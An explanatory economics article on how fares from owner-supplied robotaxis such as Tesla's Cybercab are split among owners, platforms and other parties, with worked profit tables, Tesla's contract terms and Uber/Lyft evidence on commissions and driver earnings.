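# Who keeps the returns when people own self-driving cars or AI agents that earn money on a platform

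## The parties, the payments and the arithmetic of an owner's return

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo and Zoox own the fleets they run, but a private person or a small firm could also buy such a car, send it out to work and collect part of the fares. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself over many steps. Someone could likewise pay for an agent and let it sell its work through an online marketplace. In both cases, the asset owner pays for the car or the agent and receives whatever remains after all other payments. The platform is the firm that runs the network through which the asset finds customers, and it sets the terms of access to that network. The owner's return depends on how the customer's money is divided among everyone with a claim on it.

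### One fare and the claims on it

In March 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, charged $3 plus $1.40 a mile, according to the price-guide site ThePricer, so a five-mile trip would cost $10. If a private person owned the car, the platform would first deduct its take rate, or commission, the share of the customer's payment that it keeps. Li and Zardini (2026) assume a take rate of 25% in *To Own or Not to Own?*, an economic model of privately owned self-driving cars. The platform would then keep $2.50 and pass on a payout of $7.50.

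The owner then has to pay several other parties out of the $7.50. The maker charges for the car, and the supplier of the driving software charges a fee, often monthly. A lender collects interest if the owner borrowed, and an insurer collects a premium. Someone also has to charge the battery, clean the seats, tow the car when it breaks down and help remotely when it gets stuck. In February 2026 Uber announced a package of such services for firms that run driverless cars, including financing, mapping, remote assistance, cleaning, towing and insurance. The insurance policy covers manufacturers, software suppliers, owners and fleet managers together. By selling these services, a platform can earn from the same fare twice, since it also takes a commission.

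Passengers also have a stake. If the trip's fare drops from $10 to $9, the passenger saves a dollar. With a 25% take rate, the platform receives 25 cents less and the owner 75 cents less.

### The owner's yearly profit

Over a year, the owner's position comes down to one formula:

profit = paid miles × fare per mile × (1 − take rate) − running costs − subscriptions and other fixed charges − depreciation − (price of the car × return available elsewhere)

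Paid miles are the miles driven with a passenger on board. Multiplying them by the fare and by one minus the take rate gives the yearly payout. Running costs, such as electricity and cleaning, rise with use. The owner pays for subscriptions, insurance and registration however little the car is used. Depreciation is the fall in the car's resale value through wear, age or the arrival of cheaper or better cars. The last term is the interest or dividends that the money spent on the car could have earned elsewhere. The owner is better off for buying the car only if its earnings, after the other costs, exceed that amount.

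The table below applies the formula to a car that makes 3,600 five-mile trips a year, about ten a day, at $10 each. It drives 27,000 miles, of which 18,000 are paid. The price of the car ($29,990) and the subscription ($299 a month, including routine maintenance and tyres) are those of Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, as Muller reports in *Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). The electricity cost, about 5 cents a mile, comes from *Your Driving Costs* (2025), the yearly survey by AAA, the American motoring association. Insurance and registration are AAA's 2026 averages for a medium electric sedan, as Bradley and Myhre-Nunes report in *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?* The number of trips, the cleaning bill, the depreciation and the 5% return elsewhere are illustrative assumptions.

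| | Per year | Per $10 fare |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | $36,000 | $10.00 |
| Platform's commission (25%) | −$9,000 | −$2.50 |
| Electricity | −$1,350 | −$0.38 |
| Cleaning and depot fees | −$4,000 | −$1.11 |
| Software subscription | −$3,588 | −$1.00 |
| Insurance and registration | −$3,121 | −$0.87 |
| Depreciation | −$8,000 | −$2.22 |
| 5% return on $29,990 | −$1,500 | −$0.42 |
| Owner's profit | $5,441 | $1.51 |

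The insurance figure is probably too low. AAA's average is for a car that a private person drives, and Muller notes that it is unclear which insurers will cover a privately owned self-driving car.

Everyone else in the table is paid before the owner, and most of them receive the same amount in good years and bad. This makes the owner's profit very sensitive to the fare. If the fare falls by a tenth, to $9, the payout falls by $2,700 and the profit drops by about half, from $5,441 to $2,741. At a fare of about $8, the owner makes no profit. An owner who could charge $11 would make about half as much again.

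Utilisation, the share of an asset's available time spent on paid work, matters about as much as the fare. Li and Zardini separate two measures of it. Paid utilisation counts only the time with a passenger aboard, while committed utilisation also includes the unpaid drive to the pick-up. They assume a fare of $18.75 for each hour with a passenger, a running cost of $6 for each committed hour and a daily cost of $31.72 for the car itself. If a car is available for ten hours, carries passengers for four and spends one driving to them, the owner receives $56.25 after commission and pays $30 in running costs. After the cost of the car, the owner loses $5.47 that day. With a fifth paid hour, and pick-up time in the same proportion, the owner makes $1.09.

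The $31.72 includes nothing extra for the self-driving equipment. If that equipment adds $30 a day, one of the levels Li and Zardini study, the same car needs about 9.4 paid hours a day to break even. Robotaxis also lose working time at the depot. According to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to run electric robotaxi fleets, a depot visit includes cleaning, safety checks and charger setup as well as charging, and fleets often rely on one or a few central depots.

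### Free entry, hold-up and depreciation

The $5,441 in the table is economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep the asset in the market. The owner would have accepted the 5% alone, and other people will want the extra income too.

Free entry means that anyone can add another asset, so owners keep arriving until the extra profit is gone. If 100 cars like the one in the table serve a town and 25 more join them, with no change in the number of trips or the fare, each car's paid miles fall from 18,000 to 14,400 a year. If its costs other than electricity do not change, its profit falls to about $310. The platform's commission across the town stays at $900,000, and the maker has sold 25 more cars and 25 more subscriptions. Passengers probably wait less, and they would also pay less if the platform cut fares to fill the idle cars. Owners still get their 5%, but little more. Permits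 or a shortage of cars can slow entry, which lets early owners keep the rent for longer.

Some of the new entrants may be able to accept lower fares than others. An investment owner, who buys a car only to earn from it, has to recover its whole cost from fares. Someone who would own the car anyway gains from sending it out whenever the payout exceeds the running cost. On Li and Zardini's figures, with a quarter of an hour of pick-up driving for each paid hour, that person comes out ahead at any fare above $10 an hour. An investment owner whose car is hired for five paid hours a day needs about $18.50. This comparison leaves out the inconvenience of the car being away when its owner wants it, which Li and Zardini do count. They found that where many people own cars for themselves and list the spare hours, each listed car earns too little to justify buying one as an investment.

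The platform can also reduce an owner's profit by changing its terms, even if no other owners join. If it raises its take rate from 25% to 35%, the profit in the table falls from $5,441 to $1,841. A platform that also owns cars can have a similar effect without raising its take rate, by sending the best trips to its own cars.

The ability to leave the platform protects the owner, but buying the car weakens that protection. Economists call it hold-up when one party worsens the terms after its partner has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere. Before the purchase, the buyer in the example would refuse any take rate above about 40%, because the car would not cover its full cost. After the purchase, the limit depends on what else the owner can do with the car. An owner who can sell it at the going price will still leave at around 40%. An owner who can neither sell the car nor put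 it to work elsewhere would not recover the purchase price by leaving, so it makes sense to carry on as long as the payout covers electricity, cleaning, insurance and the subscription. The platform could then take about two thirds of each fare before the owner stopped running the car. Tesla's first Cybercab contracts, which Muller describes, impose such limits by forbidding both resale and ride-hailing work without the company's permission. A platform that wants to attract more owners next year has a reason to treat this year's owners decently, but that reason seems likely to weaken once it has all the cars it needs.

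Unlike the other costs, depreciation doesn't come with a bill, but AAA (2025) calls it the most significant cost of owning a vehicle. According to AAA's 2026 figures, reported by Bradley and Myhre-Nunes, a medium electric sedan driven 15,000 miles a year loses $6,786 in value annually, about twice the $3,330 for the petrol equivalent. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* suggests that by 2030 robotaxis may lose less value per mile than private cars, because they are used more heavily and last for more miles, provided that manufacturers build them for heavy use.

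Heavy use spreads a car's depreciation over more fares, but it does not protect the owner if new cars get cheaper. The car in the table would be worth $21,990 after a year. If the maker then cuts the price of a new one by a quarter, and used prices fall in proportion, the car loses another $5,500. That wipes out the year's profit, even if the car was fully used, fares were steady and the platform stood by the owner. Lambert (2026) recounts in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one* that price cuts of this kind helped to ruin MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing firm that had bought more than 4,000 Teslas. An AI agent does not wear out, but a better or cheaper model can make it worthless just as quickly.

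### The argument for owning the machines

These sums bear on how people will get an income if machines do much of their work. Richard Freeman, an economist at Harvard University, proposed an answer in 2015 in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published by IZA World of Labor. Freeman imagines a machine that can do a person's job and earn what that person earns now. A worker who owns the machine keeps the income and gains the free time. If somebody else owns it, the worker has to look for a new job at lower pay while the owner collects the old wage. Freeman therefore holds that ownership decides whether such technology helps or harms most workers. Freeman cites a fall in labour's share of national income in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009 as evidence that income was already moving towards capital. Freeman thought that unions and redistribution through taxes could in principle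 correct this, but that both were too weak to rely on.

The thought experiment is weak because it assumes the machine will keep earning the worker's old wage. If anyone can buy the same machine, competition pushes the price of the work down towards what the machine costs to run and replace. A taxi driver who bought a $29,990 car to do the driving would then receive about $1,500 a year, assuming a 5% return, rather than a driver's wage. Most of the difference would go to passengers. Freeman's own article supports this objection by reporting Herbert Simon's 1965 analysis, in which technical progress raises the reward of whatever is hard to supply more of. Simon took that to be labour, since people can always build more machines. Freeman grants that this fits the long-run record, in which real wages have trended upward while the real return on capital has stayed roughly constant, but replies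 that Simon ignored how unequally people own the capital.

Freeman favours employee ownership, in which workers hold shares or options in their firm or take part of their pay from its profits. Freeman also mentions pension funds and mutual funds, but does not recommend that each worker buy a robot. The difference between owning shares and owning a machine matters a lot for robotaxis, because a shareholder in the platform or the maker has a claim on the commissions and subscriptions. In the town with 25 extra cars, those held up or grew while the profit on each car nearly vanished.

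The version of this idea now sold to the public is about owning a single machine. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has told buyers since 2019 that their cars could earn money while they sleep, and in September 2026 Tesla began asking businesses whether they wanted to buy fleets of Cybercabs to run on its network. Lambert objects that Tesla would keep the cars for itself if such a fleet were profitable, but a maker may sell a profitable machine to grow faster on other people's money or to pass on the risk of depreciation. Still, a maker that could run the cars itself has little reason to sell them for less than it would earn from them. It can use the price of the car, the subscription and the commission to collect whatever a buyer might hope to make beyond an ordinary return.

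## Tesla's offer to car owners, 2016 to 2026

Tesla has offered car owners a share of robotaxi income since 2016. Over that time Musk has given yearly earnings figures, percentages and dates for the offer. By early December 2026 Tesla was carrying paying passengers in Texas and Florida in its own cars, but private owners could not yet do the same with theirs. A few selected customers can now order a car built for robotaxi work, but Tesla has not yet decided when that car will be allowed to earn money or on what terms.

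### Ten years of promises

Musk first described the plan in July 2016, in a post on Tesla's website called *Master Plan, Part Deux*. An owner would tap a button in the Tesla app to add the car to a shared fleet, and the car would earn money while its owner was at work or on holiday. Musk expected this income to cover a large part of the monthly loan or lease payment and sometimes to exceed it. Tesla would run its own cars only in cities where customers' cars could not meet demand. In October 2016 Tesla named the service the Tesla Network and told buyers that they could use a self-driving Tesla for paid ride-hailing only through that network. It promised details in 2017, so buyers did not yet know what the network would charge them.

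*There's a Huge Economic Problem With Tesla's Cybercabs* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that Musk told investors in 2018 to expect a mixture of Uber, Lyft and Airbnb. In April 2019, at an investor presentation called Autonomy Day, Musk said that a car on the network could earn its owner as much as $30,000 a year in gross profit, and that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He also said Tesla would keep 25% or 30% of the revenue from an owner's car. People still quote those percentages, which Musk gave as a range years before Tesla had a service to apply them to. Neither percentage appears in journalists' descriptions of the 2026 terms.

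Many owners paid in advance, expecting taxi income. Lambert reports that they spent up to $15,000 on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and that none of them can run their car as a robotaxi. Musk also called the cars "appreciating assets", a claim that cost the leasing firm MisterGreen money. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 using its own cars. In January 2026 Musk was still telling people that they would "get paid to own a Tesla".

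On 3 September 2026, Tesla began selling rides in Austin in the Cybercab, its two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, and started circulating a "Robotaxi interest form". Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* that the form was for businesses that might buy a fleet or provide services such as infrastructure. Dow saw it as the first step towards letting anyone outside Tesla make money from its driving software, but noted that it had no option for existing owners, to whom Tesla had first made the promise.

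On Tesla's quarterly earnings call in October, Lars Moravy, the vice president of engineering, said the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. At the time, every car coming off the line in Texas was going into Tesla's own fleet. Musk added that Tesla would own the great majority of Cybercabs and that the first customers would more or less be testers (Hogan, *'End Of The Year'*). Tesla described these first deliveries as a small pilot to learn how ownership and fleet management work once cars leave its control (Potter, *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*). Under the 2016 plan, customers' cars were going to make up the fleet and Tesla's cars would fill the gaps, but Tesla now supplies the fleet itself and may let customers add cars to it.

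Tesla opened Cybercab orders to invited customers on 13 November. The car costs $29,990 before tax, less than the most basic Model 3 (Anderson, 2026, *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990*). Buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit. They must also take out an "Autonomy Subscription", which costs $299 a month after the first month, which is included with the car (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). If the monthly fee stayed the same, the car and subscription would together cost about $44,000 over four years, with nearly a third of that going to Tesla after the sale.

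Tesla had still made no private deliveries when its shareholders met on 3 December. Musk told them Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and many more sometime in 2027. According to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, the company had not finished the software an owner needs to free a stuck car, but Musk expected it within a week or two. Musk also described a future network where owners could add and remove their cars, and compared it to Uber and Airbnb, much as he had in 2018. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) notes that Musk gave no start date for the network.

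Tesla has given a date for a different car, promising to let customers put their own Model Ys, its popular family car, to paid work in the second quarter of 2027. Its earlier dates make this one hard to rely on, but paid work seems more likely for private Model Ys than for private Cybercabs because a Model Y has a steering wheel and pedals. Musk blames the slow start of Cybercab sales on the lack of these controls, since an owner has no simple way to take over a Cybercab that gets stuck.

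### What the owner controls and what Tesla controls

Cybercab buyers are not yet allowed to earn money from the car. According to 钛媒体's *特斯拉Cybercab个人购车设使用限制，且暂禁商业用途*, a Chinese news brief on the contract, Tesla forbids them to use it for ride-hailing, delivery or rental unless Tesla authorises this in writing or enables it through a product feature. Buyers cannot add the car to Tesla's own robotaxi network either. The mention of a product feature suggests that Tesla could one day allow paid work through the app without negotiating a new contract with each owner.

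The table lists the terms for the first buyers, as described by Muller and Potter in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*.

| | Tesla's part | The owner's part |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Supplies it and can suspend it if the owner breaks the agreement | Pays $299 a month, without which the car does not run |
| Operating area | Draws the zones and can change them | Uses the car inside the zones |
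| Paid work | Decides whether to allow it | Needs Tesla's authorisation |
| Choice of car for each trip, fares, commission | Has announced no terms for owners' cars | Has no stated rights |
| Insurance | Leaves it to the owner | Finds and pays for a policy |
| Upkeep | Provides routine maintenance, tyres, windscreens and roadside assistance under the subscription | Pays for the rest |
| Lending | Can allow exceptions through the app | Generally has to ride along |
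| Resale | Must give permission, and can otherwise charge at least $50,000 and disable the car remotely | Cannot sell or transfer the car freely |

The penalty for an unauthorised sale is well above the price of the car, so an owner who is unhappy with Tesla's terms cannot simply sell to someone more optimistic. The car also runs only on Tesla's software, so it cannot move to another platform. Together, these restrictions create the conditions for hold-up. But the resale clause may have a more innocent purpose, which is to deter speculators while few Cybercabs are for sale. Tesla set a similar $50,000 penalty in 2023 on buyers who resold its Cybertruck pickup within a year, when speculators hoped to profit from the first deliveries. This innocent explanation will be less convincing if Tesla keeps the clause once Cybercabs are plentiful.

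Tesla's control over the zones matters almost as much. Tesla lists eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Potter warns that the cars may actually run in a smaller area of these cities than Tesla's marketing maps show. If Tesla redrew a boundary to exclude an owner's home, the owner would lose most of the use of the car and would still need permission to sell it to someone inside the zone.

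Insurance is the least settled of the owner's costs. Tesla's software does all the driving, but Muller notes that nobody yet knows how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash. 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), a Chinese account of the December meeting that draws on CNBC, reports that an investor asked whether Tesla would offer commercial insurance to help people become owners and fleet operators. Musk offered none and said the company was concentrating on expanding the service with as close to no casualties as possible.

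An owner also depends on Tesla when something goes wrong on the road. Tesla's staff now free a stuck Cybercab by driving it remotely. Musk said it would be dangerous to open that ability to everyone on the internet, so the company is building a more limited tool for owners. The precaution is reasonable, but it means a private fleet could not run without Tesla even if the owner had mechanics, a depot and customers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, is also examining how Tesla certified a car without manual controls as meeting federal standards. If the regulator demanded changes, a private owner could lose income while the car was off the road.

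### One owner's year, as an illustration

Tesla has not yet made any payouts to Cybercab owners, so any figure for their income is an estimate. The estimate below assumes that Tesla lets owners earn money, takes 25% of each fare and keeps the subscription at $299 a month, or $3,588 a year. It also assumes that the car drives 50,000 miles a year, 30,000 of them with a passenger, which is about sixteen five-mile trips a day.

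Running costs are 25 cents a mile, with or without a paying passenger, or $12,500 a year. Electricity accounts for $2,500 of this, at 5 cents a mile. Insurance and registration add $3,121 at AAA's rates for private cars, though a taxi will probably cost more to insure. That leaves about $6,900 a year, or $19 a day, for cleaning, parking and any repairs that the subscription does not cover. After four years and 200,000 miles, the owner sells the car for $5,000.

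| | At $1.50 per paid mile | At $1.00 per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Tesla's commission (25%) | −$11,250 | −$7,500 |
| Running costs | −$12,500 | −$12,500 |
| Subscription | −$3,588 | −$3,588 |
| Depreciation | −$6,248 | −$6,248 |
| **Owner clears** | **$11,414** | **$164** |
| **Tesla receives in commission and subscription** | **$14,838** | **$11,088** |

When the fare falls by a third, the owner's income falls from about $11,400 to about $160, while Tesla's receipts fall by only a quarter, from about $14,800 to $11,100. Tesla's profit would fall by a larger proportion than its receipts because it has costs to cover, including remote staff, software, maintenance and tyres. But it does not bear the depreciation on this car, and it has already received the $29,990.

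The account leaves out one cost to the owner, the return that the purchase price could have earned elsewhere, which is about $1,500 a year at 5%. With that included, an owner at a fare of $1.00 a mile is about $1,340 a year worse off for having bought the car. The fare would have to be about $1.06 a mile for the owner to do as well as with another investment.

Both fares in the table are lower than Tesla's price in Austin in March 2026, when a five-mile trip cost $10, or $2 a mile. At $2 a mile, the owner in this example would clear about $22,700 a year after depreciation, or $28,900 before it. The figure before depreciation is close to the $30,000 gross profit that Musk promised in 2019, so his promise was not absurd for a busy car at a high fare. But it depends on that fare, which Tesla charged when the service had few cars. Tesla now has more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas alone, by its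 own count, and Musk eventually aims to build one every ten seconds, or about three million a year. Fares are unlikely to stay at $2 a mile if anything close to that number of cars is competing for passengers.

The next table starts from the $1.50 case and changes the number of paid miles, the commission or the resale value. The car drives 50,000 miles in every row, so fewer paid miles mean more empty ones.

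| Change from the $1.50 case | Owner clears | Tesla receives |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 paid miles | $17,039 | $16,713 |
| 25,000 paid miles | $5,789 | $12,963 |
| 20,000 paid miles | $164 | $11,088 |
| Commission of 30% | $9,164 | $17,088 |
| Commission of 40% | $4,664 | $21,588 |
| 25,000 paid miles and commission of 30% | $3,914 | $14,838 |
| No resale value after four years | $10,164 | $14,838 |

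Losing a third of the paid miles reduces the owner's earnings by the same amount as losing a third of the fare. In practice, the owner could reduce the loss by parking the car between trips. If the empty miles fell in proportion to the paid ones, the owner with 20,000 paid miles would clear about $4,300.

The row that combines fewer paid miles with a higher commission shows how Tesla can gain while owners lose. If more cars join and each one loses a sixth of its paid miles, Tesla can still collect $14,838 per car by raising its commission from 25% to 30%, which is within the range Musk gave in 2019. The owner's income would then fall by about two thirds, while Tesla would be better off because it would also collect from the additional cars.

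Tesla could raise its share without changing the commission by raising the subscription from its current $299. An extra $100 a month would cost the owner $1,200 a year, about as much as raising the commission by three percentage points at $1.50 a mile. At $1.00 a mile, an extra $14 a month would eliminate the owner's profit. Tesla collects the subscription however few passengers the car carries, so raising it also moves more of the risk of a bad year to the owner. Tesla may have good grounds for an increase, because it set the current price for personal use and a car that drives 50,000 miles a year will wear out its tyres much faster than a commuter's.

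Which car Tesla sends on each trip could matter more than either charge. A five-mile trip at $1.50 a mile brings in $7.50. If Tesla sends an owner's car, it keeps a commission of about $1.90. If it sends an idle car of its own, it keeps the whole fare and pays at most $2.10 or so in running costs, including the empty miles around the trip, leaving about $5.40. Whenever both cars are free and equally close, Tesla earns nearly three times as much by sending its own. When a platform favours its own assets over those of its users, this is called self-preferencing. Tesla has not announced how it would choose between cars, and there is no evidence of what it would do. But an owner who signed up without a rule on this point could be left with the trips that Tesla's fleet was too busy to take, mostly at rush hour and on weekend nights, in which case an estimate of sixteen trips a day would be optimistic.

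### The case for the offer and the case against it

Musk says he is selling Cybercabs because people should be able to share in the economics of running a driverless fleet. At the December meeting, he was more candid about the drawbacks than in his 2019 pitch. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) reports that he told an investor who wanted to buy one, "The taxi life is a hard life," and described what passengers leave on the seats. This matters for the account above, where $19 a day has to cover cleaning as well as parking and repairs.

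The offer could be attractive at a good fare. An owner earning $1.50 a mile would have about $17,700 a year left after running costs, commission and subscription, enough to recover the price of the car in around twenty months. After that, even a sharp fall in fares would not cause a loss over the whole period of ownership. Early owners would do best if Tesla let them start earning before the streets filled up with cars, but the present terms don't allow this. Owners pay the subscription and lose resale value while Tesla builds its own fleet in the same cities, so some of the most profitable months may be over before their cars carry a passenger.

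The plan works better for people who want a car for themselves, as Musk presented it in 2016, because their fares only have to cover the extra running costs. Suppose such an owner sends the car out in spare hours and sells 8,000 miles a year at $1.00 a mile, for a payout of $6,000. The car drives about 13,300 miles to sell those 8,000, which costs roughly $3,300 at 25 cents a mile. The remaining $2,700 would cover three quarters of the year's subscription. That is a useful saving, though far less than a living, and an owner who bought the car as an investment would earn almost nothing at the same fare.

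A Cybercab suits that kind of owner poorly. It has two seats, it cannot leave Tesla's zones, and its buyer generally may not lend it to a relative without riding along. A Model Y suits a family much better. If Tesla keeps its promise for the second quarter of 2027, the cars that join the network will belong largely to people who needed a car anyway. The Model Y was the best-selling car in the world in 2023, so the supply could be large even if only some of those cars have suitable equipment. Anyone who had bought a Cybercab fleet a few months earlier would then have reason to worry about Li and Zardini's result that cars offered for rides when their owners don't need them push out cars bought purely to earn.

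The critics' best evidence is Tesla's record. Lambert complains that the company has made the same pitch since 2019, collected money on the strength of it and kept the robotaxi business for itself. Tesla partly answered this in autumn 2026, when it finally put on sale a car that already works as a robotaxi in its own fleet, but buyers are still not allowed to earn money with it, which supports his complaint. Tangermann calls the economics of the fleet offer dubious and repeats Lambert's argument that Tesla would not sell a profitable robotaxi. The account above suggests a narrower objection. A Cybercab could be profitable for its owner under some combinations of fare, commission and paid miles, but Tesla would control the commission and most of what determines fares and paid miles, and it has not committed to any of the three.

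Someone who believed ARK Invest's optimistic forecast for Tesla's robotaxis had a better reason to buy Tesla's shares than its cars. ARK, an American fund manager and a prominent Tesla shareholder, estimated in June 2024 that a Tesla share would be worth $2,600 in 2029, and that robotaxis would account for nearly 90% of the company's value by then. In 2017 ARK had predicted that a driverless taxi ride would eventually cost passengers 35 cents a mile. At that fare, the owner in the account above would receive $7,875 a year after commission and spend $12,500 on running costs. The comparison is rough, because ARK assumed that the cars would become much cheaper to run.

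Tesla's call for fleet buyers suits small listed companies, which can raise money from the public and spend it on cars. One such company, KIDZ AI, plans to buy a fleet. The Cybercabs that Tesla put on sale in November are for personal use, so such plans depend on fleet terms that Tesla has yet to set out, including the split. A hundred Cybercabs would cost about $3 million. On the figures above, they would clear $1.1 million a year at $1.50 a mile and about $16,000 at $1.00. Unlike a private owner, shareholders would receive only what was left after the company had paid its managers, its auditors and the cost of its stock-market listing.

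## Uber and Lyft: what happened to fares, commissions and driver earnings

Uber and Lyft drivers were the first large group to earn fares with their own cars through a platform. They pay for the car, fuel and insurance, while the platform sets the fare, decides who gets each trip and keeps a commission. A robotaxi owner would be in much the same position, but wouldn't have to drive. Economists have studied Uber and Lyft drivers for about a decade, often using Uber's own records, so these drivers' history is the best evidence on how a platform and the people who supply its cars divide the money.

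### Fares since 2014

*Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) tracks the price of a typical trip on UberX, Uber's ordinary service, in 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017. The trip is six miles, takes 16 minutes and has no surcharge for high demand. Its price fell over the period, most sharply in January 2015 and January 2016, when Uber cut fares in many cities at once. The largest single cut in any city was 40%. Uber also raised fares, but less often and by smaller amounts.

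Uber was losing money in these years and spending its investors' capital to grow, so investors were paying for part of each ride. Passengers benefited from this. *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*, a review of the research, cites an estimate by Cohen and colleagues that passengers got $1.60 of benefit, beyond what they paid, for every dollar they spent on UberX, or about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015.

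Fares began to rise again around 2018, as Uber and Lyft prepared to sell shares to the public and came under pressure to stop losing money. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, found that passengers in Britain have paid more since Uber changed its pricing system in 2023, but the drivers in the study were no better off. A driver who gets a share of the fare should gain when fares rise, but the American data help explain why that gain tends not to last.

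### What a fare change does to drivers' earnings

A driver's hourly earnings equal the payout for an hour with a passenger on board multiplied by utilisation, the share of working time spent carrying passengers. Uber controls the payout fairly directly through the fare. Utilisation depends on how many hours passengers want to travel and how many hours drivers choose to work. When the fare rises, passengers want fewer rides and drivers want to work more, so utilisation falls.

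Hall and colleagues measured how far it falls. Uber changed the fare several times in every one of their cities, but not always in the same week, so they could compare cities where the fare had just changed with cities where it had not. They estimated that after a 10% rise in the fare:

- drivers worked about 5% more hours in total, mostly because existing drivers worked longer
- passengers spent a little over 2% fewer hours in the cars
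- utilisation fell by about 7%
- passengers waited about 6% less time for a car
- drivers' hourly earnings rose by 0.7%, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

In the first week after a 10% fare rise, drivers' hourly earnings were about 6% higher. The gain shrank to about 1% after eight weeks, as drivers worked more hours and competed for fewer trips. Fare cuts seemed to work the same way in reverse. Over the whole period, hourly earnings showed no clear trend even though fares fell a long way, because drivers spent more of each hour with a passenger.

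The example below applies these estimates to a small town where drivers work 1,000 hours a week and carry passengers for half that time. They earn $30 for each hour with a passenger, and Uber's commission is 25%. Uber then raises the fare by 10%. The payout rises by slightly less than 10%, because Uber adds surcharges less often when the ordinary fare is higher.

| | Before the rise | About two months later |
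|---|---|---|
| Payout per hour with a passenger | $30.00 | $32.34 |
| Hours that drivers work | 1,000 | 1,047 |
| Hours with a passenger | 500 | 489 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 46.7% |
| Earnings per hour worked | $15.00 | $15.10 |
| Earnings of all drivers together | $15,000 | $15,814 |
| Uber's commission | $5,000 | $5,271 |

In the first week, a driver would have made about $15.90 an hour. Two months later, the gain would have been ten cents an hour. Drivers as a group would have earned 5% more, but they would have worked nearly 5% more hours. Uber's commission would also have grown by 5%, without Uber paying for any of the extra hours.

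Hall and colleagues point out that carrying passengers uses more fuel, wears the car more and takes more effort than waiting, so an hour with fewer passengers is easier for the driver. This may explain why drivers work so much more for ten cents. They conclude that fare rises probably left drivers somewhat better off and passengers worse off, despite the shorter waits. A robotaxi's owner would also save some electricity and wear when the car stood idle, but would not benefit from the rest that a driver gets.

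There are reasons for caution about these results. Hall and Knoepfle work for Uber and own its shares, although their research contract did not let Uber review the paper before publication. Uber also had little competition in many of the cities, and it cut fares more where utilisation was low, so the cuts were not random. But Hall and colleagues found no sign that earnings or utilisation were already moving differently in those cities before the cuts, and the results barely changed when they allowed for local unemployment, seasonal weather and Uber's market share.

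Uber's own planning left out most of this adjustment. Hall and colleagues describe spreadsheets, first reported by BuzzFeed News, that Uber used when considering price cuts. In them, Uber calculated how many more trips a driver would need to earn the same as before, but did not predict whether those trips would come. A buyer who multiplies today's robotaxi fare by today's number of trips is making the same kind of calculation. The result could stop being accurate after the car's first few weeks in service.

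### Commissions after Uber separated fares from pay

Uber's commission used to be a fixed percentage. In Boston, Uber let drivers who had joined before September 2015 keep a 20% rate and charged later drivers 25%, so a platform does not always impose worse terms on people who have already committed to it. In Britain, the commission also rose from 20% to 25%.

When a platform takes a fixed percentage, a driver who knows the fare can work out the platform's share. Uber began to loosen the link between fares and pay in the United States in June 2017, and Lyft experimented with similar schemes. In Britain, Uber stopped tying pay to fares in 2023, when it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing. It now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip and keeps the difference. It bases both amounts on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors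 that it does not disclose.

Binns and colleagues got round this secrecy by using data protection law, which entitles people in Britain to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, they collected the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its mean share of the fare was still 25%, but its median share had risen to 29%. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and made a loss on others, because it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

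Uber had already answered press reports that it kept as much as 47% of some fares. A spokesman said that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the overall rate had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the unchanged mean supports Uber on this point. Uber also rejected the Oxford study (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025).

Uber could still have kept a larger share of total fares while its average commission per trip stayed the same, because it took its highest percentages from the most expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one £10 trip, of which Uber keeps 10%, and one £30 trip, of which it keeps 40%. The average commission is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, or 32.5%. With a flat 25% commission, it would have kept £10. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's income per hour of driving, after paying the driver,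 rose by 38%, from £8.47 in the two years to February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Some of that rise may be due to inflation, since prices in Britain rose sharply between the two periods.

A commission of 32.5% rather than 25% would halve the owner's yearly profit on the robotaxi in the first section's example. A promise to keep the average commission at 25% would therefore give an owner little protection unless the contract defined the average as a share of total fares. The owner would also need records to check it. Uber's British drivers have been able to see a weekly average in the app since around the end of 2024, but they can't see how each fare is split, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers what they paid.

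Binns and colleagues also compared hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs, in the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. Pay per hour spent driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger, the measure Uber prefers, fell by 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Pay per hour online, which includes time spent waiting for a job, fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. These figures imply that drivers were busy for about 60% of their time online in the first year and 53% in the second. If they had stayed as busy, they would have earned about £21.50 per hour online in the second year, so most of the loss came from longer waits.

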